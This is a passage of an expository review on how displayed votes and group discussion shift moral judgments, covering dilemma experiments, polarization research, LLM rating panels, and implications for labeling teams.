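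The weight the votes deserve depends heavily on whether the commenters judged independently. With 400 commenters, a 60–40 split is a lead of 80 votes. If each commenter were independently right just 55% of the time, the odds that the majority was right would be (0.55/0.45)^80, or more than nine million to one, and everyone in the minority ought to have switched. Most didn't, and they had good reason not to, because the commenters had all read the same one-sided account of a dispute and could often read one another's comments. They may also have shared a prejudice, in which case a large majority would prove very little.

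None of these experiments tested whether people's revised moral judgments were better, and Chen and colleagues say so explicitly about their own. Finding out why people changed their judgments would also take a different design. Researchers could have everyone answer privately, show them the same votes, and then tell half of them that the group will see their second answer. If people switch only when the group will see their answer, that indicates pressure. Asking everyone again privately a week later would show whether the change lasted. Researchers could also tell some people that the votes came from careful readers working separately and others that a computer had generated them at random. People who use votes as evidence should ignore the random ones.

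### Interfaces that display earlier votes

Raters who see earlier votes may yield to them or learn from them. Either way, their labels partly repeat the earlier ones, so the difference matters little to a team that wants independent labels.

Chen's figures allow a rough estimate of the distortion. If participants in the majority switched as often as the control group, about 3% of the time, then about 17% of those in the minority must have switched to produce the overall rate of 8.9%. At those rates, if 1,000 raters would split 600 to 400 working alone, seeing that split would lead about 68 to leave the minority and 19 to leave the majority. The team would then record about 65% for the majority verdict instead of 60%. Agreement statistics would also rise, even though no rater had heard a new reason.

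A live interface could do more damage, because the first votes shown come from very few people. Suppose that 60% of raters would independently call it wrong to take the ladder. The chance that the first two both answer "not wrong" is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so in about one in six such cases the third rater would see two votes for the minority view and none against. If she follows them, the fourth rater will see three votes to none. Chen and colleagues showed people the verdicts of hundreds of commenters, so their results don't show how strongly raters would respond to two or three votes. But the Zoom experiment used only four confederates, and the laboratory study used three.

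The simplest precaution is to hide all votes until a rater has submitted a label. If the interface then shows the votes and allows changes, the team should keep both labels and a record of what the rater saw. A team that studies public opinion should use only the first label. A team that wants considered judgments might tell raters that they are split, ask them to reread the case, and ask anyone who changes a label what they noticed the second time. The team can then distinguish a rater who corrected a mistake, such as overlooking the neighbour's request, from one who can only say that most people disagreed with her, which adds no new information about the ladder.

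## Small groups judging moral dilemmas

In other experiments, small groups discussed moral cases, so members could exchange reasons instead of only seeing one another's verdicts. Most of the researchers asked each group to agree on an answer. The experiments mainly used sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by harming one. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path.

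Psychologists call it "utilitarian" to approve of sacrificing the one person, because utilitarians judge acts by their consequences for everyone. They call it "deontological" to reject the sacrifice, after theories in which duties such as not killing can hold even when breaking them would do more good. These names describe a person's answer, not the reason for it. A person may refuse to push the man because she thinks killing is wrong, or because she doesn't want to go to prison.

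### Agreeing in the group but not in private

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, brought 73 people to a laboratory in Munich in 16 groups of four or five. They read sixteen stories in which someone breaks a moral norm to benefit a larger number of people. Half were sacrificial dilemmas. The others were closer to real life, and in some the person did good by staying silent or doing nothing. For example, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany but ignores it to save a trade deal that will create 10,000 jobs.

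Everyone first rated privately how acceptable each choice was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally), with 4 as neutral. Each group then discussed eight of the stories for three minutes each and agreed on a joint rating. Finally, everyone rated all sixteen stories again in private.

Members' first private ratings of the stories they were about to discuss averaged 3.99, and the groups' joint ratings averaged 4.25. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.45 (e^0.37) times as high for joint ratings as for those first private ratings. After the discussions, members' private ratings were back at their initial level, both for the stories they had discussed and for those they had not.

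The experiment was smaller than one would expect from the number of participants, because all members of a group entered the same joint rating. There were at most 16 × 8 = 128 separate group judgments, and some of those were lost to a technical fault.

Keshmirian and colleagues concluded that normative influence in the groups had led members to consent to ratings they didn't personally accept. If good reasons had persuaded them, they should have kept the higher ratings in private. But an average can stay the same while individual ratings change, for example if one member goes from 3 to 5 and another from 5 to 3.

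Compromise, rather than pressure, may explain a joint rating that nobody holds in private. Two people who rate an act 2 and 6 may settle on 4 as fair and then go back to their own views. Keshmirian and colleagues accept that their groups may have compromised. Compromise alone wouldn't explain why the joint ratings were higher, though, because splitting the difference leaves the average unchanged.

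The researchers suggest that the rise occurs because being in a group relieves stress. Approving of a killing or a lie is unpleasant, and people may find it easier when they share the responsibility. They lose that comfort once they are alone again. The preregistration, a research plan published in advance, did not include this explanation but listed two others. If groups had reasoned more carefully, the change should have lasted. If members had wanted to look trustworthy, they should have become less utilitarian in company, because people tend to trust those who keep to moral rules.

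To test it, the researchers ran a second experiment on Zoom with 70 people in 15 groups, who filled in an anxiety questionnaire after each stage. The groups discussed eight of the earlier stories, which the researchers selected by the size of the effect in the first experiment. Average ratings rose from 3.87 in private to 4.11 in groups, then fell to 4.01 in private afterwards. The rise was statistically significant, but the final ratings didn't differ reliably from either of the earlier ones. On these averages, people kept more than half of the shift, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect of discussion was temporary.

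Anxiety fell after the discussion, as predicted, but it fell by about the same amount again after the final private stage. If feeling calmer made people more willing to accept broken norms, their last ratings should have been the highest. Keshmirian and colleagues leave this question for further research. Participants may also have relaxed because they had seen the stories before, which can't be ruled out because nobody went through the three stages without a discussion.

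### Approving of both options

An earlier experiment had a similar result. Curșeu, Fodor and colleagues (2020), in *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, studied 221 students in 67 groups and found that groups were more utilitarian than the average of their members. They linked this to the influence of minorities rather than majorities within the groups. They didn't ask for private views after the discussion, so their results can't show whether anyone was still convinced afterward.

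Germar (2025), in *Compromising on Moral Issues*, tested the utilitarian shift in two preregistered studies and found evidence against it. His participants judged ten dilemmas alone, then in groups, then alone again. Unlike the participants in Munich, they judged both options in each dilemma, rating how acceptable each was and how far morality required it. Groups rated both options as more acceptable and less required than individuals had.

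Germar describes this as agreement on the least common denominator. If two members of a group think the journalist must publish and three think he must protect the jobs, neither side will accept that the other's choice is a duty, but they may all agree that either choice is acceptable.

This could explain the Munich result even if the groups had no special sympathy for utilitarian answers. Keshmirian and colleagues asked only about the option that broke a norm, so their data can't distinguish a utilitarian shift from greater tolerance of every option.

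A team that asks raters to choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" could have the same problem. After a discussion, five raters might all label the journalist's silence "acceptable", three because they think he chose correctly and two because they don't want to condemn him. A second question about whether he ought to have published would separate these views and show whether the group shared a judgment or had only agreed on a label.

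In Germar's studies, group judgments also moved towards the view that most members already held, and members' later private judgments changed too. The change in private judgments contradicts the first Munich experiment, in which private ratings went back to where they began. But Germar's conference abstract gives no sample or effect sizes, so it is hard to say how strongly his results count against the earlier ones.

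A majority may prevail partly because the minority keeps quiet. In *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers*, Sobeh, Vakrat and Shamay-Tsoory (2025) recorded groups of four in Haifa as they discussed ten dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. When members' private ratings were on both sides of the scale, someone argued for each side in only about two-thirds of the discussions. Both sides came up more often when the group started two against two (75%) than three against one (60%).

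Some of those who kept quiet may not have felt strongly, since ratings of 4 and 5 on the eight-point scale counted as opposite sides. Each group also had only 140 seconds to discuss and decide. But raters in the one-sided discussions heard no case for the other view, even though someone in their group leaned towards it.

### Groups that became less willing to sacrifice someone

Two studies in East Asia found the opposite shift from the one in Munich. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 119 female students in Japan whether they should pull the lever in the trolley dilemma. The students answered within five seconds, then again with no time limit, and finally after about five minutes of discussion in groups of three or four. They gave all three answers individually and didn't have to agree. The share who favoured pulling the lever fell from 52.9%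 to 43.7% and then to 37.0%.

Everyone answered in that order, and no group of students gave a third answer without a discussion. The share had already fallen by nine percentage points before anyone talked, so part or all of the seven-point fall after the discussion might have happened anyway. That second fall was a net change of only eight students, from 52 to 44.

The procedure may have made the students less willing to pull the lever by showing them objections they might not have considered. Between the first and second answers, they rated how strongly they agreed with ten statements about the dilemma. Three favoured saving the larger number, and the other seven gave reasons against pulling the lever, such as the dignity of the one person or not wanting to be responsible for harming someone.

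After talking, the Japanese students agreed more strongly that they didn't want the responsibility, though they knew that each of them would still answer individually. Those who felt this way were less likely to favour pulling the lever. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore doubt that "deontological" is the right name for many of the refusals. The students' increased reluctance contrasts with the earlier suggestion by Keshmirian and colleagues, in Munich, that groups make responsibility easier to bear.

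Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision-Making*, had groups of three friends in China decide what to do in both dilemmas, first alone and then by unanimous agreement. Among the 99 young adults, 45.5% chose to pull the lever when alone and 35.5% in groups, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.073). The share who chose to push the man fell from 24.2% alone to 3.0% in groups, or one of the 33 groups. The 84 adolescents were far more willing to act than the adults, and their choices hardly changed in groups.

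Majority rule would produce some of the adults' shift without any persuasion. If the researchers had formed groups at random and each group had followed its initial majority, the share choosing to push the man would have been

3 × 0.242² × 0.758 + 0.242³ ≈ 0.15

or about five groups out of 33. Friends probably think more alike than strangers, which would raise the expected number further. Since only one group chose to push, adults who favoured pushing seem to have given way even in some groups where they were not outnumbered. Jiang and colleagues didn't ask for private choices afterwards, so these adults may have been persuaded or may just have wanted to finish.

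The groups' explanations show little sign of deeper moral reflection. Jiang and colleagues sorted the adult groups' reasons for not pushing the man into 46 entries. In 16 of these, the groups blamed the five people for being on the tracks, in ten they mentioned legal trouble, and in two they cited a moral principle, such as having no right to decide who dies. Jiang and colleagues describe the five as workers, so blaming them for being there is a weak excuse, which discussion can produce as easily as a good reason.

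Groups became more utilitarian in Munich and less utilitarian in China, possibly because their tasks differed. Jiang and colleagues point out that the German participants judged what somebody else had done, whereas their own participants decided what they would do themselves. People may approve of another person's hard choice and still refuse to make it. The studies also differed in country, stories and whether group members knew each other, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. But raters usually judge other people's conduct, as they do in the ladder case, so in that respect their task is closer to the one in Munich.

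### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

Even if groups do approve of more sacrifices, the usual dilemmas don't show why. Anyone who favours the better outcome must also reject the norm against causing harm, so caring more about saving lives and caring less about causing harm lead to the same answer. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, give the example of people with high levels of psychopathy, who tend to prefer utilitarian answers, probably because they care less than others about causing harm, not because they care more about saving lives. The dilemmas also pair the utilitarian answer with acting, so a person who dislikes intervening in anything will look like a defender of moral rules.

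The CNI model, which Gawronski and Ng explain and defend, separates these influences by using four versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma, a hospital director has a patient with a contagious virus. In two versions, the director could give her a drug that would stop the virus from spreading but kill her, which a moral norm forbids. In one of these, the virus kills children and old people, so the drug would do more good than harm. In the other, it causes only stomach cramps. In the remaining two versions, the patient will die unless the director sends her home for treatment, which a norm requires, but moving her could spread the virus. Again, the virus is deadly to others in one version and causes only cramps in the other.

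The model has three parameters:

- C is the probability that a person's answer follows the consequences.
- N is the probability that it follows the norm, if it doesn't follow the consequences.
- I is the probability that the person chooses not to act, if neither of these decides the answer.

When the norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm, the model gives

P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

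The first term covers people who act because of the consequences. The second covers those whom neither the consequences nor the norm decides, and who act anyway. With invented values of C = 0.30, N = 0.50 and I = 0.60, the probability is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.44. Suppose that groups approve of the fatal drug 52% of the time instead of 44%. Changing any one of the parameters could produce that increase, but the other three versions would then come out differently:

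| Version of the dilemma | Alone | Groups, if C rises to 0.40 | Groups, if N falls to 0.21 | Groups, if I falls to 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, more good than harm | 44% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Norm forbids acting, more harm than good | 14% | 12% | 22% | 22% |
| Norm requires acting, more good than harm | 79% | 82% | 67% | 87% |
| Norm requires acting, more harm than good | 49% | 42% | 37% | 57% |

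A researcher who used only the first version couldn't tell groups that had become careless about killing from groups that paid more attention to consequences. In the second version, the careless groups would more often give a patient a fatal drug to spare others from cramps, and the other groups would do so less often.

Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, applied the model to groups and found that they were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but did not differ in sensitivity to norms or in general reluctance to act. This is the pattern in the table's third column. It supports a kind of utilitarian shift, contrary to Germar's results, but fits poorly with the stress explanation from Munich. If groups had merely found it less distressing to break a norm, their sensitivity to norms should have fallen.

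*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) used the same model and found that thinking about reasons strengthened the influence of norms. So extra reflection does not seem to explain why groups give more weight to consequences. One possibility is that consequences are easier to argue about. Anyone can compare five deaths with one, while a member who feels that killing is simply wrong may have little to add once she has said so. This is close to Young's worry that people can lose an argument because they run out of things to say.

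### Discussion about the worst-off

Discussion can also help people notice that they have confused two principles. In *Social deliberation systematically shifts resource allocation decisions*, Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda (2021) asked 322 participants to divide money among three strangers. In each problem, one option had the highest total, one was the most equal, and one gave the most to whoever received least, a principle philosophers call maximin.

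Equality and maximin are easy to mix up. In an invented example, one plan gives each of three strangers 500 yen, and another gives them 600, 900 and 1,200. The first is more equal, but everyone is better off under the second, including the person who gets least. Somebody who chose equality to protect the poorest therefore has a good reason to switch, but somebody who thinks inequality is bad in itself does not.

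*Deliberation Enhances Endorsements of the "Maximin" Allocation* (Ueshima and Kameda, 2019) describes the two experiments in more detail. Participants first made 40 choices alone. They then worked through a few of the problems, either alone or with a partner with whom they had to agree on answers, and made the same 40 choices alone again. Those who had talked to a partner moved from equality towards maximin more than those who had worked alone. In the second experiment, the researchers contacted some of the participants again after five months and found that the change had lasted.

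These results are better evidence of persuasion than those of any of the dilemma studies. The comparison with people who worked alone rules out the possibility that answers changed simply because people chose again. Participants also changed their answers to problems they had not discussed, which suggests they had learned a distinction they could apply elsewhere.

The conversations support the same explanation. Pairs who went back and forth between the lowest amount and the degree of inequality shifted more than others, but pairs who often mentioned the lowest amount did not. The researchers didn't control what people said, so this could partly reflect which pairs were ready to change. Still, raters discussing a moral case might benefit from a similar prompt to compare two principles, for example by asking whether borrowing the ladder was wrong because it risked damage or because it ignored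 a request.

By contrast, Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux, in *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, found that people became more egalitarian about money after ten minutes of written discussion. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because people who care mainly about the worst-off will tend to choose the more equal division when an experiment doesn't offer a choice between equality and helping the worst-off.

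### Panels of language models

Some teams now use language models as raters, and several models can discuss a case as people would. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Each model first rated moral dilemmas alone on the seven-point scale from the Munich experiments. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree.

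The copies gave more utilitarian ratings together than alone when the dilemma involved harming someone directly, such as by pushing a man off a bridge. According to a poster by Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating here by about 1.9 (e^0.64). It made no reliable difference when the harm was indirect, such as by pulling a lever. The effect varied widely in size between models, and GPT-4.1 changed its ratings only in groups of three.

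The reasons for the shift also varied between models. On the CNI dilemmas, the willingness of GPT-4.1 groups to act increased only where breaking a norm would produce the best outcome. Llama 3.3 groups also became more willing to act in those cases, but they approved more of some decisions with worse overall outcomes too. The human groups in the study by Rokosz and colleagues had shifted more consistently towards better outcomes. A panel of models can therefore reproduce the overall shift seen in some human groups without judging individual cases as those groups would.

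A panel of identical models is a weak substitute for several raters if the goal is reliable labels, because the copies learned from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes. By the earlier formula, if the correlation between their errors is 0.8, three copies are equivalent to only 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8) ≈ 1.15 independent raters. No copy can bring to the discussion a fact or an experience that the others lack, although one may produce an argument that another didn't.

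The shift also means that a single model's test results may not hold for a panel. If a team finds that one model's labels match people's well and then uses a panel of three copies to label the full dataset, the panel may be noticeably more tolerant of direct harm than the model the team tested. The team should test the panel as a whole and store each copy's rating from before the discussion, to see how far the discussion moved the labels. Newer models, or panels of different models, may behave differently and would need their own tests.

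### Does a shift make the labels better?

A utilitarian might welcome the Munich result and regret the one from China, while a Kantian might do the reverse. Because the dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, neither result can show that discussion improved or damaged anyone's judgment.

Greater sensitivity to consequences is more informative, because most moral outlooks treat a risk of death differently from a risk of cramps. A group that distinguishes more sharply between the two may have read the case more carefully. But more sensitivity isn't always better. Someone who approved of every killing that had a net benefit would have the highest possible value of C, and many people would think that person's judgment was terrible.

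The change that Ueshima and colleagues found has the strongest claim to be an improvement, at least for participants who had always cared most about the poorest person. They began to choose what served that aim, applied the distinction to new problems, and in some cases kept to it for months. They understood their options better, whether or not maximin is the correct principle.

Even a small shift in ratings with no clear meaning can change the labels in a dataset. In the first Munich experiment, the average rating rose from just below the neutral point to just above it. If the rating for a single case moved that far, a team that labeled ratings above 4 as "acceptable" and the rest as "unacceptable" would reverse the label for that case.

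If a team discusses only disputed cases, any shift caused by discussion will affect only those cases. Users of the dataset might then conclude that people are more tolerant of the kinds of conduct they disagree about, when the tolerance came from the procedure. A team can check for this by randomly choosing some disputed cases, collecting a second private label for them without discussion, and comparing these labels with private labels from the discussed cases.

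## Groups that move to extremes and groups that move to the middle

Discussion made the groups in Munich more willing to accept a sacrifice and the groups in China less willing. Other researchers look at where groups end up on the rating scale rather than which moral view gained ground. Some groups move toward one end of the scale, and others move toward the midpoint.

Group polarization happens when discussion moves a group's average view further in the direction it already leaned. Suppose three raters score how wrong it was to take the ladder, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely), and start at 6, 7 and 8. If they all give it a 9 after talking, the group has polarized. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, warns that the name is misleading, because the members become more alike as they move together towards one end, rather than splitting into two camps. Depolarization happens when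 the average moves towards the midpoint.

The first evidence came from research on risk. In James Stoner's experiments around 1961, management students decided how large a risk someone should take, and 12 of 13 groups became more daring after discussion. On other questions, such as whether to get married, groups reliably became more cautious. In both cases the groups moved in the direction their members already favored. Researchers later found the same pattern in opinions about race, politicians and the guilt of defendants.

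Sunstein separates two effects that often occur together. A group's joint decision can be more extreme than its members' initial views, and the members' private views can also become more extreme. A team that collects one label per group sees only the joint decision.

### Arguments and comparisons

One explanation for polarization is that groups share a one-sided pool of arguments. People who lean towards judging an act wrong mostly know reasons why it is wrong, and they hear more such reasons when they talk to each other.

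Suppose each of the three ladder raters starts from 5, adds a point for every reason to condemn the woman and subtracts a point for every excuse. Each knows two reasons and one excuse, so each gives a 6. If they all know different ones, the discussion brings out six reasons and three excuses, and everyone's score becomes 5 + 6 − 3 = 8 without anyone feeling pressure. If they all know the same two reasons and the same excuse, they learn nothing from one another and stay at 6.

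The other main explanation, social comparison, is that people want to hold the view their group admires, and to hold it a little more strongly than the average member. They can't tell how strongly that is until they learn the others' views. Suppose five raters who pride themselves on respecting other people's property score the case 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. The average is 6.4. The three below it had thought of themselves as strict, so they each move up to 7. The average rises to 7.2, although nobody has given a reason for a higher score.

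Sunstein cites an experiment in which people who learned one another's positions without discussing them shifted about half as far as people who talked. This fits the social comparison explanation, but he points out that the people who didn't talk may have treated the others' positions as evidence about the right answer.

The two explanations lead to opposite predictions for a group that is evenly divided. If people compare themselves mainly with their own side, each side should become more extreme and the gap should widen. If people move because of the arguments they hear, the gap should shrink, because each side hears arguments that are new to it. In the ladder example, two raters who know two reasons and one excuse (a score of 6) might meet two who know one reason and two excuses (a score of 4). Together they have six reasons and six excuses, and everyone ends at 5.

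Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, tested this with 455 students in groups split into two opposed camps of similar size. The camps moved a long way towards each other. The usual polarization also appeared but was small by comparison. The camps converged less on popular topics. This also fits the argument explanation, since people have already heard most of the arguments on those topics.

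This result doesn't rule out social comparison in groups that agree from the start. Burnstein and Vinokur argued in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments are enough to explain polarization, against critics who thought comparison motivates the shift and arguments make it easier. Sunstein also mentions an experiment on giving up money for fairness that supported comparison rather than arguments as the explanation. Repetition may contribute too, and Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) studied how people's attitudes become more extreme as they repeat them in a discussion.

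Polarization through arguments can be reasonable, as Sunstein says, because people ought to shift their views when they hear good new reasons. But the raters in the example heard six reasons and three excuses only because of who was in their group, and a different group might have heard three reasons and six excuses.

### Juries deciding how severely to punish

Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, studied this with a task close to moral labeling. More than 3,000 people eligible for jury service took part in more than 500 mock juries. They read about a person or company that had injured someone and judged how severely to punish the wrongdoer. Each juror first answered privately, and then the jury discussed the case and tried to agree on a verdict.

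Some gave their answer on a scale from 0 (no punishment) to 8 (extremely severe). On this scale the juries polarized, giving higher ratings than their jurors had given individually when those individual ratings were high, and lower ratings when they were low.

Other juries gave their answer as punitive damages, which is money a defendant must pay as punishment on top of compensation. Their awards were systematically higher than the award the middle juror had chosen alone. Following the majority can't explain this, because it would have kept the jury's award close to the middle juror's. The researchers attribute the rise to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a larger award are more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one.

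This asymmetry matters for moral labels because it doesn't depend on what the members think at the start. If condemning someone is easier to argue for than letting them off, or the other way round, discussion will push labels in that direction across a whole dataset, and a team could mistake the shift for a finding about the cases.

Individual jurors' dollar awards had been erratic, and discussion made the problem worse. The members of each jury settled on a figure, but it became harder to predict what different juries would award for similar conduct. A likely reason is that dollar amounts have no upper limit and people don't agree on how much money a given degree of blame warrants. Two juries may both rate an act 6 out of 8, but one may think that means $200,000 and the other $5 million. A team that has only one group discuss each case would not detect this variation between groups.

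### Boulder and Colorado Springs

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, grouped people who already agreed, whereas the mock juries took whoever turned up. They recruited 63 citizens of Colorado, liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs, and formed five groups in each city. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants gave their opinions privately, tried to reach a consensus with their group, and then gave their opinions privately again.

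The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Opinions became more similar within each city and moved further apart between the cities.

People's anonymous answers also shifted, so they weren't just saying what the group wanted to hear. Members of the first Munich groups may have been doing that when they agreed on ratings that they then dropped in private. But people gave their second answers right after the discussion, so those answers can't show how long the change lasted.

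All 63 people discussed the issues in like-minded groups, so there was no comparison group that answered twice without discussion. This is a less serious problem here than in the Japanese study of the trolley dilemma, because people who rate something twice tend to drift towards the middle by chance the second time, and these people moved towards the extremes.

The experiment was small and covered three political issues on which the two cities had well-known positions. Raters judging an everyday dispute, such as a quarrel about a ladder, may feel no loyalty to either answer. But the result suggests that if two teams each recruit from a different city and let their raters discuss, their datasets may differ more than the two populations do.

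### Two live crowds

In both of these studies, groups tried to reach agreement, and most of them polarized. The largest experiment on moral discussion, *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019), found a more even mix of polarization and movement to the middle. It repeated the format of the team's earlier Buenos Aires study of factual estimates, but with questions that have no answer key. The researchers analyzed 3,288 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and 582 at a TED conference in Vancouver, after excluding groups in which any of the three members did not hand in their answers.

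The Buenos Aires crowd judged four actions:

- Two siblings have consensual sex once, using contraception, and keep it secret.
- Parents hiding from soldiers smother their crying baby so that the rest of the family won't be found and killed.
- A couple legally end a pregnancy in the 20th week.
- Researchers delete an AI program that seems self-aware and has asked them not to.

The Vancouver crowd judged the last of these and a company that lets parents choose traits such as their child's height and intelligence.

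Each person rated how acceptable the action was, from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable), and used a similar scale to rate how confident they were. Then they formed groups of three and discussed each case for up to two minutes. Each group wrote down a number if all three members could accept it, and an X otherwise. The speakers on stage told them that neither outcome had any advantage. In Buenos Aires, everyone then rated the actions again alone.

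The cases divided people, with between 34% and 56% choosing 0 or 10 at the start, depending on the scenario. Most groups still agreed. About 73% of the Buenos Aires debates ended in consensus, based on the sample sizes implied by the paper's statistical tests.

Navajas and colleagues compared the average of each group's private ratings before and after the debate. The average became more extreme in 41.1% of debates, became less extreme in 42.5%, and did not change in the rest. Moves towards the middle were larger on average (1.49 points) than moves away from it (1.11 points).

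Two features of the measurement make moves toward the middle look larger. First, a group whose average is 8 can rise by only 2 points but can fall by 8. Second, the researchers counted any move in the direction of the midpoint as depolarization, even if the group went past it. A group that went from 6 to 2 would count as moving 4 points toward the middle, although it finished further from the middle than it began.

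If we combine the shares and sizes, the net movement across all debates was

0.425 × 1.49 − 0.411 × 1.11 ≈ 0.18

points towards the middle, on a scale of 0 to 10. Some of that would probably have happened without any discussion. In a control experiment, 98 students rated the same four actions twice, with a quiz about city populations in between. Those who had started below 5 rose by 0.27 points on average, and those above 5 fell by 0.15. The comparison is rough, since a group's average should drift less than one person's rating, but it gives little reason to think that discussion as such makes people more moderate.

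The figures for the whole crowd give the same impression. Each cell in this table contains the average rating, with the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings were spread, in brackets:

| Buenos Aires scenario | First private rating | Group's joint rating | Second private rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 2.3 (3.1) | 2.5 (2.7) | 3.0 (3.4) |
| Crying baby | 4.1 (3.7) | 4.5 (2.8) | 4.6 (3.5) |
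| Abortion | 5.0 (3.9) | 4.6 (3.5) | 4.7 (4.2) |
| AI program | 6.6 (3.4) | 7.2 (2.9) | 6.8 (3.7) |

In three of the four scenarios, private ratings were more spread out after the discussions than before. A dataset of joint ratings would not show this. The joint ratings are less spread out, partly because each one represents three people and partly because groups that couldn't agree gave no joint rating.

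In Vancouver, the joint ratings were further from the midpoint than the first private ratings on both questions. The average rose from 7.2 to 8.1 for deleting the AI program and fell from 3.6 to 2.9 for the genetics company. The joint figures again exclude groups that failed to agree, so the difference could come from which groups agreed rather than from anyone changing their view.

### Confident people in the middle

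Discussion made people who started at an extreme more likely to change their rating. After a discussion, 45.5% of them did, compared with 12.8% in the control experiment. Navajas and colleagues wanted to know how groups that included people with extreme views were able to agree.

They compared two ways a group of three might reach agreement. Under majority rule, two members with similar views get the third to join them. Under mediation, a member in the middle brings the other two together. Majority rule predicts that a group starting at 0, 9 and 10 will agree more easily than a group starting at 0, 5 and 10, because the first group already has two members who nearly agree. Mediation predicts the opposite, because only the second group has someone halfway between the extremes.

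The evenly spaced groups agreed more often in both cities. The effect was modest compared with that of the gap between the highest and lowest ratings, as wider gaps made agreement much less likely. The effect of even spacing may also be partly due to chance. When the researchers combined the ratings of control participants, who had not discussed the cases, into imaginary groups of three, the evenly spaced groups also converged slightly more, because only two of their members needed to drift inwards.

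Confidence provides better evidence for mediation. Groups agreed more often when the middle member was confident, but that member's confidence made no difference in the imaginary groups. Groups also agreed more often when the member who found the action least acceptable was unsure. The confidence of the member who found it most acceptable mattered less, and it had no detectable effect in Vancouver.

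Navajas and colleagues call people with moderate but confident views "confident grays". People who give extreme ratings are usually more confident, but 29.4% of those who chose exactly 5 rated their confidence at 8 or more. A confident gray may be sure that abortion in the 20th week is a hard question with considerations on both sides, while another person chooses 5 because they have no idea.

The middle member also had the most influence on the group's number. Majority voting would also favor the middle member, so this influence is limited evidence of mediation. Suppose three people start at 2, 5 and 9, and each prefers whatever number is closest to their own. The second and third would vote for 5 over any lower number, and the first and second would vote for 5 over any higher one. Navajas and colleagues showed that groups weren't just averaging their ratings, with or without extra weight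 for confident members, but those tests don't rule out a majority vote.

A vote wouldn't explain how people's private views changed, though. In groups that agreed, a person at one end later gave a rating that partly reflected the first rating of the person at the other end. In the researchers' model, the opponent's first rating had about a third of the weight and the person's own had two-thirds. The opponent's rating had no detectable influence in groups that failed to agree or in the imaginary groups. The influence was stronger when the middle member was confident.

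People who are willing to listen may both agree more easily and be more open to the other side, so reaching agreement didn't necessarily cause the influence. The researchers didn't record the conversations, so they can't say what the confident members did. These analyses are also hard for a labeling team to apply, because the "middle" member is whoever falls between the other two, even if that person's view isn't moderate. In a group at 0, 9 and 10, the middle member is the person at 9.

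### What sends a group one way or the other

That same group of 0, 9 and 10 shows how an influential middle member can produce polarization. Its average is 6.3, so if the others adopt the middle member's 9, the group becomes much more extreme. A group at 5, 6 and 10 starts with an average of 7, and if it settles on its middle member's 6, it becomes less extreme. The process is the same in both groups, and its direction depends on where the members started.

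The debates in Buenos Aires followed this pattern. Groups that reached agreement were more likely to move towards the middle than groups that didn't, but this tendency was much weaker when two members started close together and far from the third. Vinokur and Burnstein's evenly divided groups also fit the pattern, and so do the Colorado groups, which had almost nobody on the other side to pull them back.

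Groups of like-minded people don't always polarize, however. In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025) had people divide real money between themselves and a local refugee organization. Some groups were made up of people who had made similar choices alone, and others were mixed. Even groups of selfish people became less selfish after talking. According to *Deliberation and Polarization*, which reports the experiment with 216 participants, selfish people in mixed groups changed the most, and generous people kept slightly more for themselves than before.

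The change disappeared once people decided alone again. This looks like normative influence, since it is awkward to argue aloud for keeping money from refugees, whatever people do in private. An amended version of social comparison would also explain it. If members admire fairness more than they practise it, comparing themselves with one another will draw them towards what they admire rather than towards what most of them were doing.

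Discussion rules can also affect whether groups become more extreme. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports an experiment in which groups of people with similar attitudes to a linguistic minority became more extreme when they talked freely, but not when they followed deliberative norms. In *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) found that people hostile to immigration became more tolerant when they deliberated under such norms, even among others who shared their hostility. This may be because the norms brought in arguments that nobody in the group would have raised unprompted.

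The effect of seeking agreement is harder to isolate. Jachimowicz and Puppe told some of their groups to decide unanimously, while the others used the median of the members' proposals. Groups tended towards unanimity even without the requirement. In Buenos Aires, groups that agreed tended to become more moderate, but the mock juries and the Colorado groups also tried to agree and became more extreme. Wanting to agree makes members converge, but the position they converge on depends on who they are and which arguments come up.

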